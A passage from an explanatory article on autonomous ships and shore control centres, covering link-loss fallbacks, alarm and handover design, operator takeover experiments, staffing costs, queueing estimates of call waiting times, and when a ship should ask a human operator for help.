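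Current rules require a plan for a lost link but mostly let the designer decide what the plan contains. The MASS Code calls for a fallback state, a link that keeps its capacity after any single failure, and machinery that tolerates a lost link. The Indian Register of Shipping's *Guidelines on Remotely Operated Vessels and Autonomous Surface Vessels* (2021) require the vessel and its surroundings to stay safe if the link to the control centre fails.

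Britain's *Workboat Code Edition 3*, which has applied to new workboats since December 2023, gives more specific examples. According to Riviera's *Updated Workboat Code provides guidance on remotely operated vessels*, operators must assess how a vessel would enter a safe state suited to its working conditions. The vessel might hold position automatically, slow down, or warn others with lights and sound.

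Road vehicles face the same problem. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) quotes a standard under which a remotely driven vehicle must be able to reach a low-risk state by itself when its link fails. According to the standard, stopping in a straight line is unlikely to be low-risk in many driving situations.

Designers also have to decide how long a link must be silent before the ship treats it as lost. At 12 knots, a ship covers 62 metres in ten seconds and 370 metres in a minute. Ten seconds may be too long if an operator is steering directly. A ship sailing itself across open water could reasonably continue for several minutes, since it would otherwise slow down or stop for every brief interruption. The limit should depend on whether an operator is steering and how close the nearest danger is.

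*Distributed Cognition for AI-supported Remote Operations* (2025) points out that in port, software might pause a docking and cause congestion, or keep to its schedule despite worsening weather or an emergency that needs the berth. The paper proposes software that can change the plan temporarily and report its own uncertainty, but does not test the idea.

After a simulated fire in the Stockholm exercise, the control centre could no longer steer the ferry, which began to drift towards a nearby object. The operator anchored it remotely and the fire brigade took it in tow. If the ferry's link had failed completely, the anchoring command would not have reached it. IMO recommends that anchors work either autonomously or remotely in a fallback state, but only an autonomous anchor would work without a link.

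A ferry drifting at half a knot would travel about 230 metres if a rescue boat took 15 minutes to arrive, and almost 700 metres if it took 45. Costa and colleagues report that the participants strongly favoured physical emergency controls on board, such as a pin or lever that releases the anchor. Somebody would have to be aboard to use these, so the ship would still need to stop its own drift until then. The exercise took place in light wind and good visibility, which made the drift and the tow easier to manage.

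### Does a good fallback allow a later call?

A fallback gives an operator more time. With the boat two miles ahead, an operator who needs five minutes would be too late at full speed, but might just be in time if the ship slowed as soon as it called. It could then be reasonable to rely on an operator who is busy elsewhere in the centre, provided the fallback works where the ship is.

However, the ship may be harder to handle by the time the operator takes over. Suppose the boat is now 0.6 miles away, still approaching at 8 knots, and the operator needs two minutes to take over. If we ignore the time it takes to slow down, the choice is roughly as follows.

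| Ship's speed | Time until the boat arrives | Time left after takeover | The operator then has |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 knots | 1.8 minutes | None | No chance to act |
| 6 knots | 2.6 minutes | 0.6 minutes | A ship that still steers, but very little time |
| Stopped | 4.5 minutes | 2.5 minutes | More time, but a ship that must first get moving |

None of these fallbacks is comfortable, so having one is no reason to delay the call. The ship should slow down when it calls, as long as slowing is safe, because it can quickly speed up again if the operator disagrees. Anchoring takes much longer to undo, so the ship should normally leave that decision to the operator and anchor on its own only if nobody answers in time or the link has failed.

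The ship should also call while it still has a good fallback. Outside a narrow channel, it may have room to stop and wait, but once inside, with another ship close behind and a current pushing it along, it may have no safe place to stop. If fog is closing in or the data link is weakening, the ship should call before it enters the channel, even if the software could probably manage the channel alone.

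## What must the operator be told to take over safely?

A master on the way to the bridge already knows a good deal about the ship, having felt it roll more than before, heard the engine running normally and seen fog through the cabin window. An operator ashore may have spent the past hour monitoring a different ship. Operators there also lack the physical cues they would have on board and depend more on their equipment, according to *Investigating decision-making in human-machine teams* (Lynch, 2025). The support call therefore has to supply much of what a master would already know.

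Equipment can restore some of the cues an operator loses by not being aboard. Ocean Autonomy Cluster's *Situation awareness by design* describes a workstation at NTNU, a Norwegian university, with a 225-degree panoramic display, directional sound and touch feedback. The article reports better situation awareness and a lighter mental load in tests with a small ferry, but gives no figures. The workstation probably helps most when someone is steering a single vessel. An operator who has just switched from another ship still has to find out what is wrong.

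### The ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper on industrial plants and aircraft, is the classic account of this problem. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to people. The operator therefore gets the hardest cases and loses the routine work that would have been practice for those cases.

Manual skill fades without use. Experienced plant operators change a setting with a few smooth actions, while beginners overshoot and correct. An experienced operator who has only monitored for a long time may work like a beginner again. On a ship, that person might apply too much rudder, wait for the slow response and swing past the intended course. They might also be unable to tell whether the steering was faulty or they had misjudged the turn. Bainbridge argued that an operator needs more skill than usual when taking over, because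 a takeover usually means something is already wrong.

Operators also need time to understand the immediate situation. Some plant operators arrived 15 to 30 minutes before taking control, to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has to act at once does so with minimal information.

Constant watching would avoid this, but Bainbridge cited research showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep watching for more than about half an hour when little happens on the display. Requiring them to keep a log does not solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

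*Remote Monitoring of Autonomous Ships* (Porathe, 2022) describes a more active scheme from MUNIN, a European research project on uncrewed ships. Each operator would spend ten minutes of every hour virtually aboard each ship, checking its main readings. These visits could also catch cases where a ship's system has misjudged the situation with high confidence and so has not called for help.

Bainbridge suggested that operators preserve their skill by taking manual control for a short period in every shift or, failing that, by practising on a simulator. Operators of the most reliable automation may need the most training, since they get the least practice at work. Trainers cannot simulate faults that nobody has foreseen, so they also have to teach general strategies for unfamiliar problems.

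### From the alarm to the controls

Porathe, a design researcher at NTNU, has sketched a "quickly getting into the loop" display for operators who do not know what is going on when an alarm sounds. It opens automatically when a ship needs help. In the 2022 version, a vessel on the port side has failed to give way, much like the coaster in the earlier example. The operator sees:

1. A coloured border, which is yellow for information, orange for a warning and red for an alarm.
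2. An icon for the type of problem. Here it shows the other vessel's type and size, from the angle at which someone on the bridge would see it.
3. A countdown to the moment when the ship will act by itself, which is 36 seconds away.
4. A weather symbol with the wind, current and visibility. It also shows whether the COLREGs for restricted visibility apply.
5. A short text that gives the problem, the relevant rule and the manoeuvre the ship is preparing, with an option to start that manoeuvre at once.
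6. A chart or camera view of the situation.

In *Alarm and hand-over concepts for human remote operators of autonomous ships*, Porathe (2023) adds alternatives that the operator can select with a click. These include other routes for the ship and other likely routes for the approaching vessel. If that vessel's crew radios its intentions, the operator can correct the software's prediction.

Operators need to know their alternatives because an accurate alarm can still leave them unprepared. Porathe's example is the cruise ship Viking Sky, which lost power in a storm off Norway in 2019. Between five and nine that morning, its generators had set off 18 alarms for low lubricating oil, each of which cleared within seconds. That afternoon the generators shut down automatically to protect themselves, and the ship drifted to within about a ship's length of grounding. Porathe presumes, based on an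 interim investigation report, that the engineers did not realise the warnings could lead to a sudden shutdown. A better alarm would have warned them of the impending automatic shutdown and let them defer it.

Control then passes in stages. The operator can accept the ship's plan, choose another route, or set a new heading and speed. As a last resort, the operator presses a button on a joystick and uses it to control the ship's heading and movement, while the software works out the engine and thruster commands. Porathe doubts that operators who have long since lost their ship-handling skills could manage without that help.

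Throughout, the ship should have a plan and, if necessary, already be carrying it out. In *Human-Automation Interaction for Autonomous Ships*, Porathe contrasts this with Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 with 228 people aboard. Ice had blocked its speed sensors, and the automation handed control to pilots who could not make sense of their instruments.

These are design concepts, and none of the three papers tests the display with operators. The 36 seconds in the example are also too short for the operator assumed earlier, who was busy in another part of the centre and needed two minutes. Elsewhere, Porathe proposes the display for decisions one to ten minutes ahead, which is more realistic. If the software misdiagnoses the problem, it will select the wrong information and waste the operator's time, so the original radar and camera pictures should be one click away.

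### A call from the fog

In the fog case, the ship should already have called once, when the fog set in. Suppose its radar has now detected the faint echo twice. A second call might read as follows.

| The operator needs to know | Message |
|---|---|
| What the ship has sensed | Faint radar echo 3 miles ahead, detected twice. Small boat or breaking waves. Speed unknown. |
| Which sensors disagree | Cameras show nothing, but visibility is 300 metres. No AIS signal; many small boats have no transmitter. |
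| What the ship is doing | Slowing from 12 to 6 knots. Holding course. |
| How much time is left | 7 minutes, if a boat is approaching at 12 knots. |
| What happens if nobody answers | The ship will turn 40 degrees to starboard, where radar shows no other echoes. |
| What the ship is asking | Are small boats fishing here? Is the turn to starboard acceptable? |

The message includes the visibility so that the operator does not take the empty camera picture as evidence that there is no boat. The time is a cautious estimate. With the ship at 6 knots and an oncoming boat at 12, the distance between them would shrink at 18 knots, so it would take eight minutes to close by the 2.4 miles available before the ship had to act. The stated time is one minute shorter because the ship cannot slow down instantly.

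The message also makes clear that the ship is already slowing down. In the Norwegian harbour trial, several operators could not tell whether the vessel was acting or only suggesting an action. The two questions at the end give the operator something definite to do, unlike "assistance required". The message is more like an officer's briefing than a bridge alarm, and the masters surveyed about emergency calls rated briefings much more highly.

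### How to show doubt

If the chart marked the faint echo with the same symbol as a tanker, the operator would not see why the ship had called. Several minutes of unprocessed radar pictures would contain the reason but take too long to read. A reasonable compromise is a dashed symbol with a small strip beside it showing which radar sweeps detected the object and which missed it. Shading could mark the water the cameras cannot see.

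Any percentage shown to the operator needs a label identifying what it measures. One of Porathe's sketches shows a certainty index of 98 next to the ship's proposed route. In the fog case, such a number could be the probability that the turn complies with the COLREGs, that it will clear the echo, or that the echo is a boat. The software might calculate a 98 per cent probability of clearing the echo but only an 83 per cent probability that the echo is a boat.

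The display also should not hide faults. Bainbridge warned that automatic control can hide a failure by compensating for it until it no longer can, and argued that automation should "fail obviously". Tracking software can similarly hide missing data if it keeps moving a symbol smoothly along its predicted path after the radar has lost the object. The symbol should instead fade or show the time since the last detection.

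A lost data link creates the same risk for the whole picture. Porathe proposes running a copy of the ship's software ashore to keep simulating the ship and its surroundings during a short interruption. This would help the operator keep track of the situation, provided the screen clearly marks the picture as a simulation. The simulation might not include a boat that appeared after the link failed.

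### Do explanations help?

*Operationalising Automation Transparency for Maritime Collision Avoidance*, by van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, defines a system as transparent if it discloses what it is doing, why, and what it will do next. The same group tested the idea for *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness* on 34 navigators, who had to interpret information from an automatic system for avoiding collisions and groundings. Van de Merwe's doctoral thesis, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, reports that transparency affected the navigators' situation awareness and task performance but not their mental workload, and concludes that it is a prerequisite for effective supervision.

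Other results are less favourable. *Improving decision transparency in autonomous maritime collision avoidance* (Madsen, Brandsæter and colleagues, 2024) found that participants preferred displays that helped them predict what would happen next. But extra information did not improve every aspect of situation awareness, and some participants tended to become passive. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* reports three plant-control experiments in which transparency helped people supervise automated components, but found no such benefit when the automation carried out whole procedures. Navigation software is more like the second kind of automation, so designers should not assume that more information will help.

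A selective explanation might avoid overloading the operator. Jose, Madsen and colleagues (2026), in *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?*, built software that compares the ship's chosen manoeuvre with an alternative the operator might have expected. The planner gives each manoeuvre a total cost, made up of separate costs for collision risk, breaking the COLREGs, leaving the planned route and so on, and chooses the manoeuvre with the lowest total. To explain the choice, the software finds the cost *f* with the largest value of

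*f*(alternative) − *f*(chosen manoeuvre).

Suppose the software gives a turn 2 penalty points for collision risk and 3 for leaving the route, and gives slowing down 9 and 0. The turn is better because its total is 5 rather than 9, and its main advantage is that its collision risk score is 7 points lower. The software translates this into terms a navigator uses, such as passing the other vessel at 0.8 miles instead of 0.2.

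Four experienced officers tried the system in four simulated encounters each, accepting or rejecting the proposed manoeuvre. The explanations helped them understand the purpose of the planner's manoeuvres, and were most valuable when several vessels were involved, but could also add to the officers' workload. Jose and colleagues therefore suggest showing them on demand or only in certain situations. The method is biased because it cites only the criteria on which the chosen manoeuvre does better and never explains its disadvantages. The simulation also gave the planner every vessel's exact position, so the explanations could not include uncertainty about a radar echo.

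Mariners seem open to such help but cautious about it. *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations* (Jirak et al., 2026) analysed 66 completed surveys, about half of them from captains or watch officers. Respondents assessed pictures of a simple encounter and a crowded one, first alone and then with advice from a simulated assistant. Their trust was almost the same in both scenes. They generally found the advice easy to understand, but tended to disagree that it had changed what they intended to do. In their comments, they worried about faulty sensor data, GPS spoofing and junior officers no longer learning to judge traffic for themselves.

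The simulated assistant always gave correct advice, so the survey cannot show whether an explanation would help someone notice a mistake. This is the most important thing to test for a ship that calls because its data are poor. A trial could include some cases where the software has misread the radar and measure how often operators reject its plan.

Zhang and colleagues reviewed 100 studies and found that unsafe operator actions cluster in handovers and emergencies. They propose a display that estimates the operator's mental state and adjusts how much explanation it gives. This could prevent overload, but a wrong estimate might hide information the operator needs. A short, fixed message with details on request is easier to test and learn.

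### Where takeovers go wrong

*Analysis of human errors in human-autonomy collaboration in autonomous ships operations* (Cheng, Veitch and colleagues, 2024) uses data from 16 licensed navigators and 16 gamers who supervised simulated passenger ferries on a canal in Trondheim. The data come from a larger experiment, which *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels* (Veitch, Alsos and colleagues, 2024) also reports on.

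In each test, a ferry stopped to let one boat pass, which left the ferry in the path of a second boat. The second boat would hit it unless the participant took over within 20 or 60 seconds. The easier version had one ferry and light traffic, and the harder one had three ferries and heavier traffic. The table gives the share of participants who took over before the collision.

| Time available | Task | With a warning | Without a warning |
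|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | One ferry | 100% | 75% |
| 20 seconds | Three ferries | 75% | 0% |
| 60 seconds | Either | 100% | 100% |

The warning made the most difference when participants had little time and three ferries to watch. Each percentage comes from only a few trials, and a small canal ferry can manoeuvre far more quickly than a cargo ship, so the pattern is more useful than the exact times.

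Even operators who took over before a collision often did so too late to do it well. Cheng and colleagues counted a takeover as adequate only if both boats were still further away than the combined length of a boat and the ferry, about 15 metres. In their statistical model, 69 per cent of takeovers met this standard with 60 seconds available, and 20 per cent with 20 seconds. Only 12 per cent of the steering that followed was adequate in the model, meaning that the operator had a plan and kept both boats at that distance. Ten collisions happened before the operator had taken over and three afterwards, so delay caused more collisions than poor steering did.

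Navigators did no better than gamers, and waiting 30 minutes instead of five did not significantly delay takeovers. Both results seem to be weak evidence against Bainbridge. Steering a small simulated ferry with a joystick requires little of a navigator's training, and people in an experiment expect something to happen. The researchers also made sure that participants watched the screens and could see and hear the warnings, so the results don't show how often a tired operator would miss an alarm on a quiet night.

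### Can the operator know more than the ship?

In the fog case, the operator sees the same faint echo that the software detected. An experienced mariner might notice that it comes and goes with the swell, but may be no better than the software at telling whether it is a boat. *Role of Onshore Operation Centre and Operator in Remote Controlled Autonomous Vessels* (2024) describes a simulation suggesting that operators may make poor decisions in complex waters because their situation awareness is limited. Having an operator re-examine poor data is therefore a weak reason for the ship to call.

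The operator can get more information from other people, for example by phoning the local fishing cooperative or calling the possible boat by radio. The earlier calculation gave a probability of 0.83 that the echo was a boat. The next table shows the updated probability for three possible results of these calls, using assumed values for how strongly each result should count as evidence.

| What the operator learns | Odds multiplied by | Probability of a boat |
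|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | | 0.83 |
| The cooperative has a boat without AIS in the area | 5 | 0.96 |
| All the cooperative's boats are in harbour | 0.2 | 0.50 |
| Nobody answers the radio call | 0.6 | 0.75 |

Even the most reassuring answer leaves a 50% chance that a boat is there, because the boat might come from another harbour. Silence on the radio is weak evidence that the water is clear, since a crew hauling in nets may not hear the call. The ship should therefore keep clear in every case. The enquiries can still improve the manoeuvre. The cooperative might know that the boat's nets lie to starboard, where the ship was about to turn, or the boat's crew might answer and agree on which side to pass.

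People also know things about a place that no sensor measures. Porathe's great-grandfather, who captained a coastal steamer in the 1930s, knew that in a westerly storm there was a strip of smooth water 40 to 50 metres from a cliff at Islandsberg in Sweden, where the incoming waves and those reflected from the cliff cancelled each other out. An operator responsible for ships on several coasts may not know any of them this well, so control centres have a reason to assign people to waters they know.

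Software could take over some of this work. Designers could add local knowledge to its database, and Porathe already allows for a ship that answers radio calls automatically. Authority is harder to automate because, under the MASS Code, the master should approve changes to the voyage plan. Software can calculate how late the ship would arrive if it waited outside a fishing ground for the fog to lift, but a person has to decide whether to accept the delay and take responsibility for that decision.

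With seven minutes left, an operator who needs two minutes to understand the situation has five for phone and radio calls. With only three minutes left, the operator would have one minute for calls and could do little more than accept or reject the turn based on the ship's own poor data.

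## What do support calls cost, and how many ships can one operator support?

When a ship calls, the operator may be busy with another one. Every call uses staff time and the data link, takes attention from the rest of the fleet and may slow the voyage. If most calls are unnecessary, the operator may take the next one less seriously. Employing fewer operators for the same number of ships makes a centre cheaper to run, but it also makes these problems matter more.

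### What a control centre costs

*Quantitative assessment* (Kretschmann, Rødseth and colleagues, 2015), part of the MUNIN project on uncrewed ships, estimated the cost of a centre for 90 ocean-going bulk carriers. On each shift, 15 operators would watch six ships each, supported by three backup operators, three supervisors, three engineers and three captains. Because of shifts, holidays and training, each of these posts needs 5.7 employees. With 15 planners and administrators who work only by day, the centre would employ 169 people.

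| Item | US dollars per ship per year |
|---|---|
| Staff of the control centre | 116,000 |
| The centre's rent, power, software and training | 10,000 |
| Maintenance crews in port | 135,000 |
| Wages, travel and food of the crew no longer aboard | 945,000 saved |

Equipping the centre would cost another $2.1 million, or about $23,000 per ship, and the equipment would last between 3 and 13 years. The estimate uses wages from 2014, so the proportions are more useful than the amounts. The centre's staff would cost about an eighth of what the owner would save on the crew.

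The cost per ship also depends heavily on the ratio of six ships to one operator. The centre's employees would cost an average of about 61,500 dollars a year each. At that rate, giving each operator three ships instead of six would add about 70,000 dollars per ship per year, and giving each operator one ship would add about 350,000. The true increases would be smaller, because operators would earn less than the captains and engineers included in the average. Kretschmann and colleagues expected the uncrewed ship to be worth 7 million dollars more than a conventional one over 25 years. Having three ships per operator would use up at most a quarter of that gain, but having only one could use up a large part of it.

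Savings of this size require a ship with no crew aboard. Man and Persson (2026), in *Human Factors Challenges in Future Remote Operations for Electrified Short-Sea Ro-Ro Ferries*, interviewed and observed 44 maritime professionals, mostly in the Nordic countries. One company that runs a control centre told them that its business model depended largely on cutting crew costs, which it estimated at 50 to 60 per cent of operating costs on short routes. As long as the rules require those crews aboard, the centre is mostly an extra expense.

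### What one call costs

By the same estimate, keeping one post filled around the clock costs about 40 dollars an hour. A 12-minute call uses about eight dollars of an operator's time, so wages alone are a poor reason to avoid calling.

The delay caused by a support call can cost more than the call itself. A ship that slows from 12 knots to 6 during a 12-minute call arrives six minutes later. If it did this every four hours on a two-week voyage between Europe and South America, it would lose about eight hours, or 2.5 per cent of the voyage. On the ferry routes that Man and Persson studied, many crossings take only 10 to 30 minutes, so one six-minute delay could disrupt the timetable.

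Communication costs depend on what the operator does. The MUNIN project rejected simple remote control for ocean voyages partly because satellite links were expensive and had little capacity in some regions. Satellite capacity has grown greatly since then, but an operator who needs little data for light monitoring may need live video when the ship calls for help. If the operator then takes the controls, the link's delay must also be short. Remote pilotage specialists told Man and Persson that a delay of more than about one second might be unacceptable in a time-critical manoeuvre.

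The effect of the interruption is harder to measure. While the operator answers one ship, nobody may be watching the others, and going back to them takes effort. Man and Persson's interviewees worried about a "carryover effect", in which an operator applies what they know about one ship to another. For example, an operator who has just turned one ship to starboard into open water might assume that the next ship also has room to starboard.

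Safety studies of one operator steering one vessel do not cover this risk. Schipper and Hijdra (2025), in *Exploration of safety risks in remote controlled sailing*, assumed that the operator had no tasks that conflicted with navigating the vessel and keeping it safe. An operator responsible for six ships has conflicting tasks whenever two of them need attention at once.

### After many false alarms

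Engineers on one hybrid ferry told Man and Persson that nearly half of all alarms were false, mainly because battery sensors had failed. Engineers on another described blackouts that set off hundreds of alarms at once. These are estimates from two ships' engine rooms, not counts of navigation calls, but a control centre would receive such alarms from every ship it supports.

Even accurate software will make many unnecessary calls if real problems are rare. Suppose it assesses 10,000 situations, of which 20 need a person. If it calls for help in 95 per cent of those and in 2 per cent of the harmless ones, it makes 19 necessary calls and about 200 unnecessary ones. Halving the 2 per cent rate would still leave about 100 unnecessary calls.

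An operator who learns that ten calls out of eleven need no action may reasonably begin to put off answering until other work is done. In the earlier example of an oncoming boat, the operator had 4.2 minutes to respond and needed two, so this habit could easily use up the 2.2 minutes to spare. The engineers on Viking Sky likewise had little reason to think the next oil alarm would be different after 18 had cleared by themselves.

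Neither Man and Persson nor the MUNIN trials measured how much false alarms slow later responses, so the size of the effect in a control centre is unknown. Raising the alarm thresholds can also make alarms come too late. *From desk to field* (Man, Lundh and colleagues, 2015) describes MUNIN trials in which badly chosen thresholds delayed the alarms. One participant complained that the alarm "didn't give us a proper time to react".

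A call can be justified even if it turns out to be unnecessary. If the software cannot identify a faint echo in fog, calling is the right decision, even if the echo turns out to be waves. A centre that counted every such call as a false alarm would push its designers towards software that guesses instead of calling for help.

### Where the figure of six ships came from

MUNIN treated six ships per operator as a hypothesis to test. *Final Report Shore Control Centre* (MacKinnon, Man and Baldauf, 2015) describes a workstation with a dashboard for each ship. Each dashboard sorted 145 items of information into nine groups, each with a green, yellow or red flag, so an operator with six ships had 54 flags to watch. A yellow flag meant the operator should pay attention, and a red flag meant they should act immediately.

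The first two rounds of trials, in 2014 and 2015, tested one event on one ship at a time, such as an engine fault or a vessel that failed to give way. In the trials that Man and colleagues describe, four master mariners and an engineer took turns as operator, captain and engineer. One operator missed an alarm while busy with several tasks. Another tried to resolve a collision risk alone and later admitted, "I called the captain late". The captain then had to assess the situation from scratch, with even less time left. Operators had no rule for when they had to ask for help, so they faced the same problem as the ship in deciding when to call.

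A third round, in May 2015, tested the harder case, in which one or two ships raised several alarms while the operator also dealt with distractions such as radio calls. Participants generally coped by setting priorities, but said this took a lot of concentration. MacKinnon and colleagues marked the result "inconclusive" because they had analysed only limited data, and warned that more complex events might still overload an operator.

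Their summary nevertheless states that the tests did not refute the six-ship hypothesis. That is accurate, but a small trial can easily fail to refute a false hypothesis. One related test, of whether operators could take direct control, also gave them plenty of time. The other vessel was, for example, four nautical miles away. If both ships were making 12 knots and meeting head-on, the operator would have ten minutes, more than twice the deadline in the oncoming-boat example.

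Arholm (2019), in *Enhancing operator situational awareness through enhanced design of Shore Control Centre interface*, points out that MUNIN did not explain why it chose six ships per operator. Arholm divided 13 people into groups that monitored one, three or six simulated ships. Those with three or six reported lower situation awareness and a higher workload than those with one. Each group had only about four people and the display was an early version, so the results could reflect a poor interface as much as a human limit. *Human factor issues during remote ship monitoring tasks*, which describes simulator trials with six participants, suggests that better equipment alone would not be enough, because human problems could remain even in a system built from reliable parts.

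If an operator spent ten minutes of every hour virtually aboard each of six ships, as in the MUNIN scheme described earlier, there would be no time left for calls. Arholm describes a lighter version with five minutes per ship, followed by half an hour of passively watching all six. If each ship also made a 12-minute call every four hours, the calls would average 18 minutes per hour, which would fit within that half-hour.

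More recent plans assign fewer ships to each operator. One company told Man and Persson that it envisaged two navigators and one engineer for four to six ships, or two to three ships per navigator. According to Workboat365, Massterly's current trial has three ships per operator.

### One ferry or three

The best experimental evidence on the number of ships comes from the canal-ferry simulation by Veitch and colleagues, introduced in the previous section. They varied five factors, each with two settings, and had 32 participants intervene twice. In the first case, the automation detected the danger and handed over control. In the second, the participant had to notice the danger and take over. Participants performed worse with three ferries, with only 20 seconds available, and without the decision support system that warned of the danger.

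Cheng and colleagues analysed data from the same experiment and reported figures for each factor. The table shows how often participants failed to take over before the collision, averaged with equal weight over the other conditions in the model. The p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a difference in takeover time at least as large as the one observed.

| Factor | Easier setting: failures | Harder setting: failures | p-value |
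|---|---|---|---|
| Time available | 60 seconds: 0% | 20 seconds: 38% | below 0.0001 |
| Warning | On: 6% | Off: 31% | 0.007 |
| Ferries and traffic | One ferry, light traffic: 6% | Three ferries, heavy traffic: 31% | 0.035 |
| Waiting beforehand | 5 minutes | 30 minutes | 0.16 |
| Experience | Navigators | Gamers | 0.99 |

The table gives no failure rates for the last two factors because neither significantly affected takeover time. In these figures, removing the warning was as harmful as adding two ferries and heavier traffic. But everyone who had 60 seconds took over in time, even with three ferries and no warning. One operator can therefore support more ships if those ships call early, so a centre needs to know how much notice its ships give before choosing its staffing ratio.

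Participants with three ferries had fifteen other boats to monitor, while those with one had fewer than ten, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of more ferries from the effect of more traffic. Those with three ferries also had to switch the main view between them to find the one in danger. Some of the smaller effects, which depend on several factors at once, are not very reliable either, because there were 32 possible combinations of settings and only 32 participants. In a 2023 draft, Veitch and colleagues reported that gamers did better under certain combinations of ferries and decision support, but in the published paper they concluded that neither group excelled.

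### Waiting for a busy operator

These experiments mostly tested whether an operator could handle a single emergency. A centre also has to plan for a second ship calling before the operator has finished with the first. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, gives a rough estimate of how often that would happen.

Suppose one operator supports ten ships. Each calls every four hours on average, so the operator receives λ = 2.5 calls an hour. A call takes 12 minutes on average, so the operator could handle at most μ = 5 an hour and is busy for a fraction ρ = λ/μ = 0.5 of the time. If calls arrive at random and their lengths follow an exponential distribution, with many short calls and a few long ones, the probability that a call waits longer than a time t is

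P(wait > t) = ρe<sup>−(μ − λ)t</sup>.

For the deadline of 4.2 minutes, or 0.07 hours, this gives 0.5 × e<sup>−0.175</sup> = 0.42. An operator who is free half the time would therefore answer 42 per cent of calls after the deadline. The next table compares three ways to reduce this share. Its last column allows for the two minutes the operator needs after answering, which leaves 2.2 minutes for waiting.

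| Arrangement | Average wait | Waits over 4.2 minutes | Waits over 2.2 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One operator, ten ships | 12 minutes | 42% | 46% |
| Half as many calls | 4 minutes | 19% | 22% |
| Calls half as long | 2 minutes | 15% | 19% |
| A second operator | 48 seconds | 6% | 8% |

Halving the length of calls helps slightly more than halving their number, so a ship that shortens its call by sending a clear message helps the other ships nearly as much as itself. Adding a second operator helps most, because a call then waits only if both operators are busy.

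A late answer does not always cause an accident, because many calls have much longer deadlines and a ship with a safe fallback can wait. The main reason to avoid unnecessary calls is that an urgent call may come while the operator is busy with one. A routine question about a buoy uses only eight dollars' worth of the operator's time, but it may keep another ship waiting while a coaster bears down on it.

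Sorting calls by urgency helps only if the operator can interrupt the current call. Suppose one call in ten is urgent. If urgent calls go to the front of the queue but the operator finishes the current call first, 36 per cent of urgent calls still wait more than 4.2 minutes. If the operator can leave a routine call immediately, the figure falls to 4 per cent. The ship whose call is interrupted must then be safe without an answer, and the operator must be able to tell from the first few words which call matters more.

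### Ships per operator is an incomplete figure

Sharing ships between operators can shorten waits even when the ratio of ships to operators stays the same. Suppose each ship calls once every 12 hours. With one operator for six ships, 7 per cent of calls wait more than 4.2 minutes, compared with 1 per cent when two operators share twelve ships. One operator with six ships could reach 1 per cent only if each ship called no more than about once every three and a half days.

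If the 15 operators in MUNIN's plan shared all 90 ships, and each ship called every four hours, fewer than one call in 10,000 would have to wait. But no operator could know 90 ships equally well, and each would need longer to understand an unfamiliar one. The calculation also assumes that one ship's call does not make another's more likely, which is wrong in the conditions that worry designers most.

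### When fog makes many ships call at once

A fog bank can reach several ships within minutes, and under the rules described earlier, each ship should then call. The ten ships in the earlier example together make 2.5 calls an hour on average. If those calls come in groups of five every two hours, the operator is still busy half the time. But if each call takes exactly 12 minutes, the first ship in a group gets an answer at once and the others wait 12, 24, 36 and 48 minutes.

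| How calls arrive | One operator: waits over 4.2 minutes | Two operators: waits over 4.2 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 42% | 6% |
| In groups of five | 80% | 60% |

A second operator almost solved the problem when calls were independent, but now makes only a modest difference. Answering all five ships in time would take five operators, most of whom would have little to do in clear weather. A centre that staffed for the average number of calls would therefore have too few operators on the worst days.

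Backup operators have the same limitation. MUNIN planned one backup for every five operators, who would together monitor 30 ships. If fog covered all 30 ships, the six people would have 30 calls to handle, and the last ships would wait 48 minutes. At one centre that Man and Persson visited, a backup operator takes over monitoring the whole fleet when the regular operator is busy with a critical event. Participants thought this arrangement might be fragile with more ships.

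Calls caused by fog may be easier to handle together than the example assumes. An operator could order five ships to slow down and then look at each in turn. A centre could also use forecasts to bring in extra staff before the fog arrived. Neither measure helps much with a sudden satellite failure or a software fault that affects every ship of the same type.

How many ships one operator can support also depends on how the centre assigns them. The previous section gave a reason to let operators specialise in waters they know. But an operator with six ships on one coast could get six calls at once when fog comes in, while an operator with ships on six coasts would usually get calls one at a time. A reasonable compromise would be to pair operators who cover different coasts, so that each specialises in one area but knows the other well enough to help.

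### When calls become too rare

Operators need some calls to keep their skills, so fewer is not always better. If an operator supported six ships that each called every three and a half days, a call would come about every 14 hours and the operator would be busy less than 2 per cent of the time. Many eight-hour shifts would pass without a call. The operator would answer quickly if alert, but would get little practice.

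Arholm's review of earlier research describes an experiment in which the more reliable the automation was, the less often people noticed when it failed. It also describes a maritime study with 12 participants, in which all but one of those without special training missed a failure that triggered no alarm. Man and Persson's interviewees expected similar trouble on short ferry routes, where long uneventful periods could leave operators bored just before they were needed.

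The canal-ferry experiment gives weaker support. Participants were more bored after 30 minutes of monitoring than after five, but Veitch and colleagues found only minor effects on performance. In one result from Cheng and colleagues' data, participants did better after the longer wait. When they had 20 seconds to take over, half of those who had waited 30 minutes kept both boats at a safe distance, compared with none of those who had waited five. These figures come from only a few trials.

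Cheng and colleagues suggest giving operators suitable activities during quiet periods to keep them attentive, an idea from research on automated cars. Checking on ships that have not called would be a better activity than answering unnecessary support calls, because operators can schedule the checks, use them to practise reading radar and camera pictures, and stop at once when another ship needs an answer. Unnecessary calls arrive at random, and operators learn from them that calls can wait.

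## How sure must the ship be before it acts without asking?

A support call is worth making if the risk the operator removes outweighs the time the call takes and the delay and distraction it causes. To compare the two, a designer has to express both in the same unit, usually money.

Suppose the software has already found the best manoeuvre it can manage alone. Let *p* be the probability that this manoeuvre ends in an accident, *L* the loss if it does, *e* the share of that risk an operator would remove, and *c* the cost of a call. If the ship acts alone, its expected loss is *pL*. If it calls, it pays *c* and still bears the risk that the operator can't remove, which is (1 − *e*)*pL*. Calling is cheaper when

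*pL* > *c* + (1 − *e*)*pL*, which simplifies to *p* × *e* × *L* > *c*.

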